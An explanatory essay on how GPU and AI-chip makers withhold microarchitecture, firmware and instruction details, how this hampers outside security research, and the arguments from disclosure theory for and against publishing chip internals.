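# Undocumented GPU and AI accelerator internals as a barrier to security research

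## What GPU and AI chip makers publish and what they withhold

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw images, and AI companies now use GPUs to train and run large models. NVIDIA sells most of the GPUs in data centres, and AMD and Intel are smaller rivals. Google and Amazon also design AI chips for their own clouds, the TPU and Trainium respectively, and there is less public information about these chips than about GPUs.

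These companies all explain at length how to program their chips, but they explain far less about the microarchitecture, the internal design that carries out instructions, including caches, schedulers, counters and memory controllers. This matters for security because cloud companies run different customers' work on the same hardware and promise to keep it separate. An outside researcher who wants to test that promise usually has to start by reverse engineering the chip. How much reverse engineering is needed depends on which part of the chip the researcher is studying.

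### The layers of an NVIDIA GPU

Most programmers use NVIDIA GPUs through CUDA, the company's programming platform. NVIDIA publishes programming guides for this top layer and a reference for every function a program can call.

The layer below CUDA is the instruction set (ISA), the machine instructions a chip accepts. NVIDIA has two instruction sets and fully documents only PTX, which no GPU runs directly. NVIDIA describes PTX as the instruction set of a virtual machine. The compiler turns CUDA code into PTX, and the driver can later translate the PTX into instructions the installed GPU accepts, so old programs keep working on new chips. The public manual, NVIDIA's *PTX ISA*, reached version 9.3 in May 2026. It includes a memory consistency model, the rules for when one thread's writes become visible to another.

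NVIDIA publishes little about SASS, the instructions its GPUs run. Its *CUDA Binary Utilities* has a table of SASS instructions for each generation from Turing to Blackwell, and a newer edition adds Rubin. Each entry gives the instruction's name and a few words of description. The description of CCTL, for example, is "Cache Control", which doesn't specify which cache or what kind of control. The tables don't show how each instruction is encoded in binary or how long it takes to run.

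NVIDIA supplies a disassembler, which turns a compiled program into readable SASS, but no official tool for writing SASS by hand. Huerta and Cruz (2025), in *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores*, used a third-party tool to find out what else an instruction contains. Every SASS instruction carries control bits that determine when the hardware runs it. If an addition takes four cycles and the next instruction needs the result, the compiler writes a four into a "stall counter", and the GPU pauses that group of threads until the counter reaches zero. The hardware does not check whether the number is right, and when the researchers set it wrongly, the program returned a wrong answer. Anyone writing a precise low-level test of the chip needs to know such rules, but Huerta and Cruz found the documents they started from "often ambiguous or incomplete".

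The developers of Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, run into the same gaps when making NVIDIA cards work on Linux. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* lists the sources they use, both official and reverse-engineered. One outsider reconstructed the instruction encodings for the Hopper and Ada generations. Another obtained a list of instructions and their codes by collecting the disassembler's error messages. NVIDIA does have a document on instruction timings for recent chips, but shares it selectively. Red Hat holds it under a non-disclosure agreement, and a developer who is missing a number has to ask one of two colleagues on a chat channel.

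The driver is the software through which the operating system manages the GPU. NVIDIA now publishes the part that runs inside the operating system's kernel but keeps the rest closed, including the part that CUDA programs use. The driver controls the chip by sending it commands and writing to control registers, small storage cells that switch hardware functions on and off. Official material on these commands and registers consists mostly of header files, which list names and positions for programmers to include in their code. According to Mesa, where a header is missing, the published driver code sometimes has it.

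Firmware is vendor software that runs on small processors inside the GPU and controls boot, memory and security. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, has at least three such processors: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2). All three appear in NVIDIA's diagrams, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues complain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) that their functions and interactions remain largely undocumented. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced the roles together from patents, a white paper and the driver's behaviour, but found that NVIDIA's public accounts conflicted. In a conference talk, NVIDIA staff said the FSP sets up the chip's confidential mode and proves its identity, while NVIDIA's patents assign both jobs to SEC2. The team thinks the discrepancy doesn't affect security,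 since both processors are inside the part of the chip that customers have to trust.

NVIDIA publishes white papers and tuning guides that describe how its GPU microarchitecture changed from one generation to the next. It writes them for people who want faster programs, and they leave out most of how the hardware works. According to Huerta and Cruz, academic studies still use a design that NVIDIA launched in 2006 as their baseline.

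The last layer is memory mapping. A GPU spreads its data across many memory chips and, within each chip, across banks and rows. A formula in the memory controller determines which row each address maps to. Mesa's list of official documents includes no description of that formula. People who write graphics drivers can do without it, but finding it is the first step in some of the attacks described below.

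### The protections that rest on hidden parts

The most basic protection is the separation of processes. Each program on a GPU has its own range of addresses, and the driver, firmware and memory hardware together ensure that those addresses lead only to that program's data. Even with this protection, programs on the same GPU can share caches and memory channels.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into partitions, up to seven on an H100, each with its own share of the computing units and memory. NVIDIA markets the partitions as isolated from each other, so a cloud company can rent them to different customers. Whether the partitions share any other hardware depends on the microarchitecture.

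GPU confidential computing, which NVIDIA introduced with Hopper, is meant to protect data even from the owner of the host machine. Gu and colleagues explain that it requires a similar CPU feature, which shields a customer's virtual machine from the operator, and that it encrypts data traveling between that virtual machine and the GPU. The data must be unencrypted in the GPU's own memory while the chip computes on it. The customer's assurance therefore comes from attestation, a signed report that proves the chip's identity and firmware to a remote user.

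Attestation depends on secure boot, in which the chip checks NVIDIA's digital signature on each piece of firmware before running it. On Hopper, the driver passes the GSP's firmware to the FSP. The FSP, whose own code is closed, starts that firmware only if the signature is valid.

Attackers can get round such protections without breaking any access rule by using a side channel, which is a leak of information through timing, power or another by-product of computation. If two programs share a cache, for example, one can time its own memory reads and infer from the slow ones which data the other has just used. This requires no mistake by the victim, who sees no sign of it.

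A covert channel is a hidden path through which two cooperating programs exchange data when they should be isolated from each other. One program might load a shared part of the chip heavily to send a 1 and leave it idle to send a 0, while the other reads the bits by timing its own requests. A malicious program that has obtained a secret but has no network connection can leak it this way.

Rowhammer lets an attacker change data in memory that the hardware blocks them from writing to. Memory cells store bits as tiny electric charges, and rapid, repeated access to one row can disturb the charges in nearby rows until some bits flip. To target particular data, the attacker needs to know the memory mapping, which determines which addresses lie in neighbouring rows.

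Researchers have published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs through caches and electromagnetic emissions, and have found isolation problems in MIG. Gu and colleagues note that such attacks typically assume an attacker who shares the victim's working environment and has direct access to the GPU. This assumption limits the attacks, but a stranger who rents time on the same card roughly meets it.

### What NVIDIA opened in 2022, and what moved into firmware

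For most of its history, NVIDIA shipped its Linux driver as machine code, without the source code. In May 2022 it released the source of the driver's kernel modules, which run inside the operating system's kernel with full privileges, under the MIT and GPL open-source licences. NVIDIA presented this as a way to improve the driver's "quality and security". The first release was for data-centre GPUs, and support for consumer and workstation cards was still at a trial stage.

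Two years later, NVIDIA made the open modules the default, beginning with version 560 of the driver. Blackwell and later GPUs now require them, as does confidential computing, according to NVIDIA's driver notes. The published code helped outside researchers. Gu and colleagues added their own logging to it and could trace which of the chip's security processors handled which request, though they could not do this with the closed components.

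Over the same period, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the GSP, a processor in NVIDIA's GPUs since Turing (2018), took over initialisation and management tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the CPU. NVIDIA says this is faster because the GSP has quicker access to the hardware. The news site Phoronix reprinted a fuller account by an NVIDIA developer in *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. The developer explains that the core of the proprietary driver, the "Resource Manager", has one portion that runs on the CPU and another that runs on the GSP. NVIDIA releases the GSP portion only as binary files.

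In *GT 1030 not supported by the 580 kernel driver*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the open kernel module stopped on a card without a GSP, with a message that the card lacked the required processor. This is better evidence of the shift to the GSP than file size. The blog threedots.ovh found that the main binary was 44 MB in the proprietary kernel driver and 6.3 MB in the open one, but the proprietary file also contains other firmware and supports older GPUs, so the difference doesn't measure how much moved to the GSP.

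The open kernel modules do not work without the closed firmware. The published source shows the requests the driver sends to the GSP and the responses it gets back, but readers have to guess or experiment to learn what happens in between. The user-space part of the driver, which CUDA programs call, is the same closed software whichever kernel modules a customer installs.

### What AMD and Intel publish

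AMD has published instruction-set manuals for its GPUs going back to the Radeon R600 of 2006, and they include the binary format of each type of instruction. It also publishes this information as machine-readable files, with encodings, operands and written descriptions. Another AMD page collects microarchitecture overviews and documents on performance counters, which are built into the chip and record what it is doing. *Researchers Reveal GPU Architecture's Warped World*, on the commentary site xpu.pub, claims that GPU vendors in general withhold even their instruction sets, which is wrong for AMD and about half right for NVIDIA's SASS.

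Huerta and Cruz needed timing experiments to learn how NVIDIA's instructions wait for one another. For AMD's, they read the manuals, which describe an explicit wait instruction and three or four counters for each group of threads.

Phoronix's *AMD Publishes RDNA 3.5 ISA Documentation* reported that AMD now publishes fewer hardware documents than it once did, because it prefers to spend the engineering and legal effort on its open-source Linux driver and let that code serve as the reference. Phoronix's *AMD Says They'll Be Open-Sourcing More Of Their GPU Software Stack* observed in 2024 that firmware is the main exception to the openness of AMD's software.

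The start-up Tiny Corp ran into faults in AMD's micro engine scheduler, the firmware that distributes work on RDNA 3 GPUs, and complained publicly. AMD responded by publishing a document about the scheduler and saying that source code would follow, according to Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation*. The document gives an overview of the scheduling design, and AMD warns that it is not a programming guide. AMD still releases firmware for its security processor only as binaries. When the AMD engineer Alex Deucher updated one of them in the public Linux firmware collection in September 2025, in a change titled *amdgpu: update PSP 14.0.3 firmware*, his only explanation was a reference number from AMD's internal records.

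AMD launched its newest data-centre GPU, the MI455X, on 23 July 2026 as the first of its CDNA 5 generation. Earlier that month, AMD's machine-readable specifications went only as far as CDNA 4, for which it had also published a full manual, *CDNA4 Instruction Set Architecture* (2025). *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves*, an article by the hardware site Chips and Cheese, worked out many of the new instructions without a CDNA 5 manual, using code in LLVM, an open-source compiler project to which AMD contributes.

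For many years, Intel has published reference manuals for its graphics processors that describe their instruction encodings and registers, and its Linux graphics driver is open source. Intel releases the firmware that schedules work on its GPUs only as a binary, as AMD does. Researchers therefore start with much better knowledge of the instructions and registers on Intel and AMD GPUs than on NVIDIA's, but they have only binary firmware to study on all three.

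### Missing documents, locked firmware and licence terms

People who call a chip "closed" can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

Nothing stops researchers from working out details that a vendor hasn't documented, but it takes labour that the vendor could spare them by publishing a manual. For example, NVIDIA did not document the stall counters in its instructions, but a university group with one graphics card and enough patience could explain them.

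Signatures and encryption are technical restrictions on what researchers can do with firmware. A signature lets the chip reject firmware that anyone other than the vendor has altered. A signature alone does not stop researchers from copying and studying the code, but it prevents experiments that require running a modified version on the real chip. Encryption hides the code from everyone without the key. A vendor that published complete manuals would still have good reason to sign its firmware, because otherwise an attacker who controlled the host machine could load their own.

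Licence terms make certain kinds of study a breach of contract without hiding or locking anything. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) covers CUDA release 13.3 and the display driver. Under section 1.2, users "may not reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble" any portion of the software, or "bypass, disable, or circumvent any encryption, security, digital rights management or authentication mechanism" in it. The section has no exception for security research.

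These terms apply to NVIDIA's software, not to the silicon. On a plain reading, they don't prohibit researchers from writing their own programs and timing them on a GPU. They may prohibit taking apart the closed part of the driver to see how it sets up memory protection.

Another clause in the same section forbids reverse engineering the output of NVIDIA's tools to translate it for other makers' chips. This clause has little to do with security. In *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*, Tom's Hardware traced it to online terms from 2021 and said it appeared to target ZLUDA, a project for running CUDA programs on rival GPUs, and some Chinese chip makers.

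The licence for version 550 of NVIDIA's driver, which Debian reproduces in its Linux packages, also forbids reverse engineering of anything supplied in binary form and allows users to run the firmware only on NVIDIA's products. Although AMD publishes manuals, the licence for its GPU firmware, also reproduced by Debian, lets people copy and redistribute the files but permits "no reverse engineering, decompilation, or disassembly". Intel has used the same wording for at least some of its firmware, according to a package list from Automotive Grade Linux.

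Countries differ in how far their courts would enforce such terms against a researcher. But NVIDIA can apply some pressure without going to court, by ending the user's CUDA licence. It may do so immediately if the user violates its intellectual property rights, or if the user leaves any other breach uncorrected for thirty days. The user must then stop using the software and destroy every copy. A laboratory that also relies on CUDA for other work therefore has reason to consult a lawyer before using a disassembler.

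## The case for keeping chip internals private

The arguments for withholding chip internals come from vendors and from security theorists who were mostly thinking about software. The reasons include both security and competition, and a good reason for hiding a design from a rival company may not justify hiding it from a university.

### Making attackers do the work themselves

Documentation saves attackers work. A published memory mapping, for example, would spare a Rowhammer attacker the trouble of working it out.

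NVIDIA applies similar reasoning to the security bulletins it issues about flaws in its products. According to its *PSIRT Policies*, the rules of its product security incident response team, a bulletin should tell customers enough to protect themselves without "verbose details allowing malicious users to take advantage of the information". These rules cover flaws NVIDIA already knows about, so applying the same reasoning to ordinary design documents is a further step, though a natural one.

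Many security specialists dismiss relying on secrecy as "security through obscurity". CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, has partly defended it. One goal of security is to raise the opponent's "work factor", the effort a successful attack takes, and secrecy raises it. But CERIAS warns that a system is brittle if it depends mainly on a secret, because the protection disappears once the secret is out.

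However, secrecy also makes chips harder for defenders to study. An attacker has to work out a chip's internals only once, and can then share the results with others.

### Swire's model of when secrecy helps

Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy adviser in the Clinton White House, tried to work out when secrecy is worth having. Cryptographers say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire reconciled the two in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. He rates a disclosure on two scales. One is how much it helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would have missed. The other is how much it helps defenders, by teaching them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. He names each of the four combinations:

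| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

Publication makes sense in the open source case and secrecy in the military case. When disclosure would help both attackers and defenders a lot, the choice depends on which side it would help more and whether defenders can be told privately.

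Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an early draft of the theory, argues that computer security usually differs from military defence because attackers can try again. Its example is a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first intruder but is much less use against the second if the first survived and radioed a warning. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each one and can't tell each other what they learned.

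Mass-market software meets none of the three conditions. Swire imagined a designer who sets traps on eleven of the twelve ways into a program, so that trying any of those eleven freezes it permanently. The traps would make a hacker with only one copy hesitate, but someone with many copies could lose a few and keep trying.

A gaming GPU is much like packaged software in this respect, because anyone can buy one, run as many timing tests as they like at home and publish the results, without the vendor seeing the tests. Chips that customers can only rent, such as Google's TPU, come closer to Swire's conditions for secrecy. He pointed out, while defending his article on a security mailing list, that an attacker may lack continuous access to software "running on someone else's system". But a cloud customer can usually rent the chip again, so the operator can limit and monitor repeated tests more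 easily than it can prevent them.

Aitel (2004), who finds software flaws professionally, objected on the same list that Swire used "attack" for two different activities. Researchers first analyse a program on their own machine, where they control everything, and someone might later use the results against a live system. The distinction matters a good deal for GPUs because an attacker could spend months studying a card at home, then make a single attack on a cloud customer who uses the same model. The victim would see this as a first attempt, but the attacker would already know where the hidden defences were.

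The two men also disagreed about how hard it is to find new flaws. Swire said programmers had repeatedly told him that it takes hard work and expertise. Aitel replied that it was about as hard as the pay suggested, since most people who do it earn somewhere between a petrol-station attendant and a first-year lawyer.

Vendors have a better argument on Swire's other scale, the help to defenders. According to Swire, openness helps defenders when there are many users, when no private channel reaches only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them all to adopt a fix. The large cloud companies don't fit that description, because there are few of them and the vendor knows who they are and can brief them under a non-disclosure agreement. Individual owners of NVIDIA cards fit it much better.

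Outsiders also can't repair a GPU the way they might repair an open-source program, because only the vendor can change the silicon or sign new firmware. But they can still act on what they learn. For example, a cloud company that knew which cache two customers shared could stop putting them on the same card. Many microarchitectural details therefore seem to belong in the "information sharing" cell, where publication would help both attackers and defenders, rather than in the "military" one.

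Swire's model cannot show how much disclosure would help each side. It ranks its factors as high or low without attaching numbers, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) observed. Swire (2004) framed his article as a question about how far Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if everyone knows its design, applies outside cryptography.

### Flaws that vendors cannot patch quickly

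A software company can fix a flaw with an update, but a chip maker can't change a circuit that is already in a customer's server. New firmware or a new driver can sometimes work around the flaw, though this may slow the chip down. Otherwise the flaw lasts until the customer replaces the chip, so early disclosure could leave users exposed for years without a fix.

NVIDIA's rules for handling flaws reflect this concern, although they cover software as well as chips. Its response team posts a bulletin only after it has finished its own process and there are sufficient updates or workarounds, or a plan to disclose them later. In its policy for outside reports, NVIDIA says that coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and waits to publish it, protects its customers. The finder may discuss the flaw publicly once NVIDIA has released an update or advice on limiting the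 harm. NVIDIA's bug bounty programme, which pays for reports, has stricter terms that require participants to get written permission before they publish anything.

All this supports delaying publication of a particular flaw, but it is a weaker reason for never describing how a cache works. Even when nobody can fix a flaw, customers who know about it can respond, for example by keeping sensitive work off shared cards.

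Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether even the ordinary cycle of finding, announcing and patching does any good. Suppose a well-meaning researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw at the same moment, and they break into machines whose owners are slow to patch. Rescorla calls the cost of those intrusions C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p_r. In that case there is a period of private exploitation, at a cost of C_priv, and then the flaw becomes public anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

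p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For instance, if the private phase did a quarter as much damage as the public phase, disclosure would reduce the expected damage only when the chance of rediscovery exceeded 80%.

Rescorla looked for signs that two people were likely to find the same flaw. If researchers were using up a limited stock of flaws, they should find fewer as a program aged. He took flaws from a US government index as it stood in May 2003 and studied the releases they affected. In four systems he examined closely, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, he found no statistically significant decline. The data were consistent with a constant rate of discovery, which would mean a very large stock of flaws and little chance of rediscovery.

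Rescorla then tried assumptions that favoured disclosure. Pooling all the flaws made the number remaining appear to halve roughly every three years, although he thought biases in the sample exaggerated the decline. Even if attackers eventually found every flaw, harm now would be worse than the same harm later. If future harm is discounted at 3% a year, discovery by attackers would have to be 12% more damaging than discovery by researchers for disclosure to be worthwhile. At a 12% discount rate, it would have to be 52% more damaging. Rescorla doubted the difference was that large, because heavy private use of a flaw tends to reveal it.

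The case for privacy is weakest on the chance of rediscovery, meaning that someone else finds the same bug independently. One participant on a cryptography mailing list said that in his experience, people very often find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question was open and needed more study.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that were fully disclosed with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and increased the risk of a first attack, as vendors would expect. But according to an LSE blog post that appears to describe the same study, the attacks also stopped sooner and their total number was about the same. The post's explanation is that defenders also put countermeasures in place sooner.

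Some of Rescorla's conditions hold more strongly for a GPU than for the software he studied. He assumes that a fix arrives with the announcement. If a silicon flaw has no fix, the number of vulnerable machines falls only as owners retire them, so C_pub, the harm from attacks after disclosure, could be much higher. But a cloud company can fix a driver or firmware flaw across its whole fleet at once, and Rescorla says that faster patching strengthens the case for disclosure.

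Other conditions of his argument probably don't hold for GPUs. He expects private attacks to be discovered quickly, citing an estimate of about a month. But the victim of a GPU side channel sees no sign of it, so private use could continue for much longer and C_priv could be high. His estimate of rediscovery also assumes that researchers look in different places and find flaws in random order. People studying GPU isolation have fairly few shared caches, memory channels and controllers to examine, so they may well find the same flaws.

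Rescorla also limits his argument to new examples of known kinds of flaw, and says that research into new classes of vulnerability may be well worth doing. Research that first shows a kind of leak on a GPU could fall within that exception. He is also writing about announcing flaws, and his formula doesn't cover publishing a description of a scheduler, which announces no flaw but makes flaws easier for vendors' customers, researchers and attackers to find.

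### Trade secrets and the freedom to redesign

Chip makers also hide their designs from one another. A detailed account of NVIDIA's memory controller could show a rival how NVIDIA makes its chips fast, and some of NVIDIA's largest customers, including Google and Amazon, design competing chips.

Swire treated this motive separately in a later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. Whether disclosure helps or harms security is largely independent of whether it helps or harms a company's business. Protecting trade secrets is a business reason to withhold information, but disclosure can also help a business, as when a published standard attracts developers. NVIDIA's choices fit this account well. It documents PTX, which brings programmers to its platform, and says much less about SASS, which they rarely need.

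According to a column in Communications of the ACM, vendors have a right to protect trade secrets, but some critical systems must still be trustworthy. In a 2001 draft, Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society, a relevant concern because one company sells most data-centre GPUs. Secrecy may also hinder researchers more than competitors, because a rival chip maker can pay a laboratory to take a GPU apart, while a university group often can't.

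Engineers have a more sympathetic reason for keeping details private, which is that programmers start to rely on whatever a company documents, and the company then has to keep it or break their programs. NVIDIA says that its instruction sets can differ between generations, and even between products of the same generation, and that this is partly why PTX exists. Because PTX keeps old programs working, engineers can change the layers beneath it.

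The freedom to change undocumented internals has some value for security. If a cache design turns out to leak information, NVIDIA can replace it in the next generation without requiring anyone to rewrite software. Swire's draft describes a similar defense, in which a landowner fills in old pits and digs new ones between attacks so that the intruders' map is out of date. The analogy slightly overstates the benefit for chip makers, since a GPU generation stays in use for years, which gives attackers time to map it.

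Vendors can, however, publish a chip's internals without promising that later chips will work the same way. AMD's instruction-set manuals each cover particular chips, and any vendor could state that a document describes one chip and may not apply to the next.

### NVIDIA's internal testing

A vendor's own security team can read the circuit designs, the firmware source and the records of past mistakes. It can also test a chip before it goes on sale, while the silicon can still be changed. Under Rescorla's argument, a vendor with closed firmware has another advantage, because it can fix a flaw in a routine update without announcing it. He notes that the balance may change when a company can do this, but he also mentions persistent rumours that attackers study such updates to find out what changed.

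NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team attacks products to find their weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the team found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits in firmware for baseboard management controllers. These small processors let administrators control a server remotely, even when it is switched off. The work shows real skill, but it concerns equipment around the GPU rather than its internals.

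NVIDIA credits the same team on its acknowledgements page with at least eleven CVE records from 2025, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It also credits outside finders there, including a researcher at Shanghai University.

NVIDIA has also changed how it writes some of its firmware. Programmers usually write firmware in C, where a small slip can let a program read or write beyond its own data. SPARK is a language designed for formal verification, which uses software tools to prove mathematically that a program is free of certain errors. In *Exterminating Buffer Overflows and Other Embarrassing Vulnerabilities with SPARK Ada on Tegra*, a talk at NVIDIA's developer conference, Ochem (2020) said that the company had been investigating SPARK for its most sensitive firmware since 2018.

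Most of the published detail comes from Ochem's employer, AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools and has an interest in reporting success. AdaCore's case study *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* describes a 2018 trial in which NVIDIA converted two low-level security applications from C to SPARK in three months. According to AdaCore, the team saw major improvements in the robustness of both programs and judged that the gains justified the cost of training and new tools.

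NVIDIA had its own team attack firmware written in SPARK. The team decompiled the program, turning its machine code back into something readable, but AdaCore reports that they had to look beyond the software for a weakness. They found one in RISC-V, the publicly documented instruction set of the processor that ran the firmware, and exploited it by "glitching" the chip, or disturbing its operation to cause an error. This would have been hard for an outsider without the firmware's source or the chip's design.

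NVIDIA has also used SPARK for attestation. AdaCore's *NVIDIA Using RecordFlux and SPARK to Implement SPDM for Secure Computing* describes the two companies' work to implement part of version 1.1.0 of SPDM, an industry-standard attestation protocol, for the firmware of processors that NVIDIA designs. The effort is sensible because this code has to parse messages that an attacker might have written. However, a proof that the code never reads beyond a message doesn't show that the chip is free of timing leaks or that the designers specified the right checks.

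Customers have to take most of NVIDIA's internal security testing on trust, because they see the flaws the company chooses to announce and can't tell what its team left untested. NVIDIA's own chief security officer wrote in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that product security requires "rigorous internal testing, independent validation and full compliance with global cybersecurity standards".

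## The case for publishing chip internals

People who want chip makers to publish more agree with NVIDIA's security chief that product security needs independent validation, but they argue that outsiders can't validate much without knowing how the chip works. The oldest version of this argument comes from cryptography.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military cipher systems, which Petitcolas (2023) lists in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. The second is that the system must not require secrecy, so that no trouble follows if the enemy steals it. The third is that its users must be able to change the keys easily. An army that follows both rules only has to keep its keys secret, and it can quickly replace them. Petitcolas extends this to security systems in general, arguing that any secret may get out, so a system should have few secrets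 and they should be easy to replace.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the same assumption in his 1949 paper on the mathematics of ciphers, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". This made the problem easier to solve, but he also thought it was "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because the enemy would probably find out eventually.

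Shannon's theory also gives a way to measure how much security a hidden design adds. An enemy who doesn't know which of three types of cipher is in use can treat the type as part of the key. If each type has the same number of keys, this triples the possibilities, while adding one random letter to the key would multiply them by 26. A GPU's undocumented memory mapping is a poor key in this sense, because cards of the same model presumably share it and their owners can't change it once an attacker has worked it out.

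Kerckhoffs's principle applies directly to the parts of a GPU that use cryptography. For example, NVIDIA could publish its firmware source code and secure boot would still reject altered versions, as long as the signing key stayed secret.

Shannon's maxim that the enemy knows the system applies less well to a shared cache. An attacker who knows how a good cipher works still learns little from an encrypted message without the key. But a program that shares a cache with its victim can observe the leak directly, and the operator has no key to change. Designers who assumed from the start that attackers would know the cache layout might have divided the cache between customers. Once a leaky chip is in use, though, publishing its cache layout helps attackers far more than publishing a sound cipher would.

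The principle is also about what designers should assume, and they can follow it without publishing anything. Advocates of publication therefore need another reason to think that chips become safer when outsiders know how they work.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions.

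He started from models of how software becomes more reliable as people test it. Testers find the obvious flaws first, and each later flaw tends to take longer to find. After long testing and fixing, further tests reveal flaws at a rate of roughly K/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and K depends on how good the product was at the start. The expected time to the next flaw is therefore about t/K.

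Suppose K is 1 and defenders have spent 10,000 hours testing a fully documented chip and fixing the flaws they found. An attacker with the same documents would need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw they missed. Now suppose the vendor withholds the documents, which makes every flaw five times harder to find. The defenders' 10,000 hours achieve as much as 2,000 hours with documents, so more flaws remain. An attacker with documents would find one in about 2,000 hours, but this attacker lacks them too and needs five times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

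The two effects cancel only if secrecy slows both sides equally. In general, the attacker needs the defenders' testing hours multiplied by the attacker's slowdown and divided by the defenders' slowdown:

| Whom secrecy slows | What the defenders' 10,000 hours are worth | Time the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the vendor publishes | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Both sides, fivefold | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
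| Attackers only, fivefold | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Defenders fivefold, attackers twofold | 2,000 hours | 4,000 hours |

GPU makers could reasonably claim to be close to the third row, because their own engineers have all the documents. Anderson thought this kind of head start in software would soon stop mattering, because tens of thousands of outside testers would do far more work than the insiders. That seems unlikely for GPU isolation, because few outsiders study it.

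If NVIDIA's engineers did 8,000 of the 10,000 hours of testing and outsiders did the other 2,000 at a fifth of the speed, the total would equal 8,400 hours of testing with documentation. An attacker slowed fivefold would need 42,000 hours to match it. Publishing would reduce this to 10,000 hours unless it also attracted more testers. To keep it at 42,000, outsiders would have to contribute 34,000 hours instead of 2,000. On these assumptions, secrecy is the better policy.

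Advocates of openness can dispute the assumptions. Secrecy may slow attackers less than researchers, since a criminal group can ignore licence terms that would stop a university laboratory, and a spy agency can steal the documents. In-house testing may also be less effective per hour. Anderson wrote in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the argument, that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than competitors or ambitious students. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, and they put a lot of effort into breaking the system.

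Vendors also have to fix the flaws that people report. Anderson's group found that makers of security products preferred to keep quiet about flaws and often acted only after publicity. The group once gave a vendor nine months before publishing, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Anderson also suggested that open designs may start out with fewer flaws, because people work more carefully when they expect others to read the result.

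Anderson's model, however, assumes that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it, which they can't do with a flaw in silicon. For a chip already in use, publication could therefore speed up attackers without removing any flaws, although the next generation of chips might benefit. Anderson also accepted that a vendor might keep its products closed to avoid the cost of fixing a sudden rush of reported flaws.

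Another difficulty is that a product may have a huge number of flaws, each hard to find. Anderson imagined a system with a million flaws, each turning up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker would find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who worked for a million hours would find only about a thousand, and would probably miss the one the attacker used. This is close to Rescorla's reason for doubting that finding and fixing flaws does much good. Both objections matter less if GPU flaws are concentrated in a few shared parts.

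Anderson also assumed that flaws are independent, and he gave an example of what can happen when they aren't. Banks use special cryptographic processors to protect cash-machine PINs. These had been around for some 20 years, and although some manuals were online, few people outside the payment industry took notice of them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value as protection. The example partly supports openness, because the long quiet period had misled the banks about how secure the processors were. But it also suggests that manuals do little good if nobody is interested enough to read them.

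Anderson had little data on which effects matter most. He noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have been tested far more. He inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testers. Counts of reported flaws are weak evidence for this, because they also depend on how hard people look and what they choose to report.

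### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

Secrecy also affects buyers who have no interest in finding flaws themselves. If a vendor hasn't described part of a chip, the buyer can't rule out that the part has a hidden function.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a Hopper-generation chip made for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, and wanted NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks". A backdoor is a hidden way round a system's normal access controls. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentioned that some US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips.

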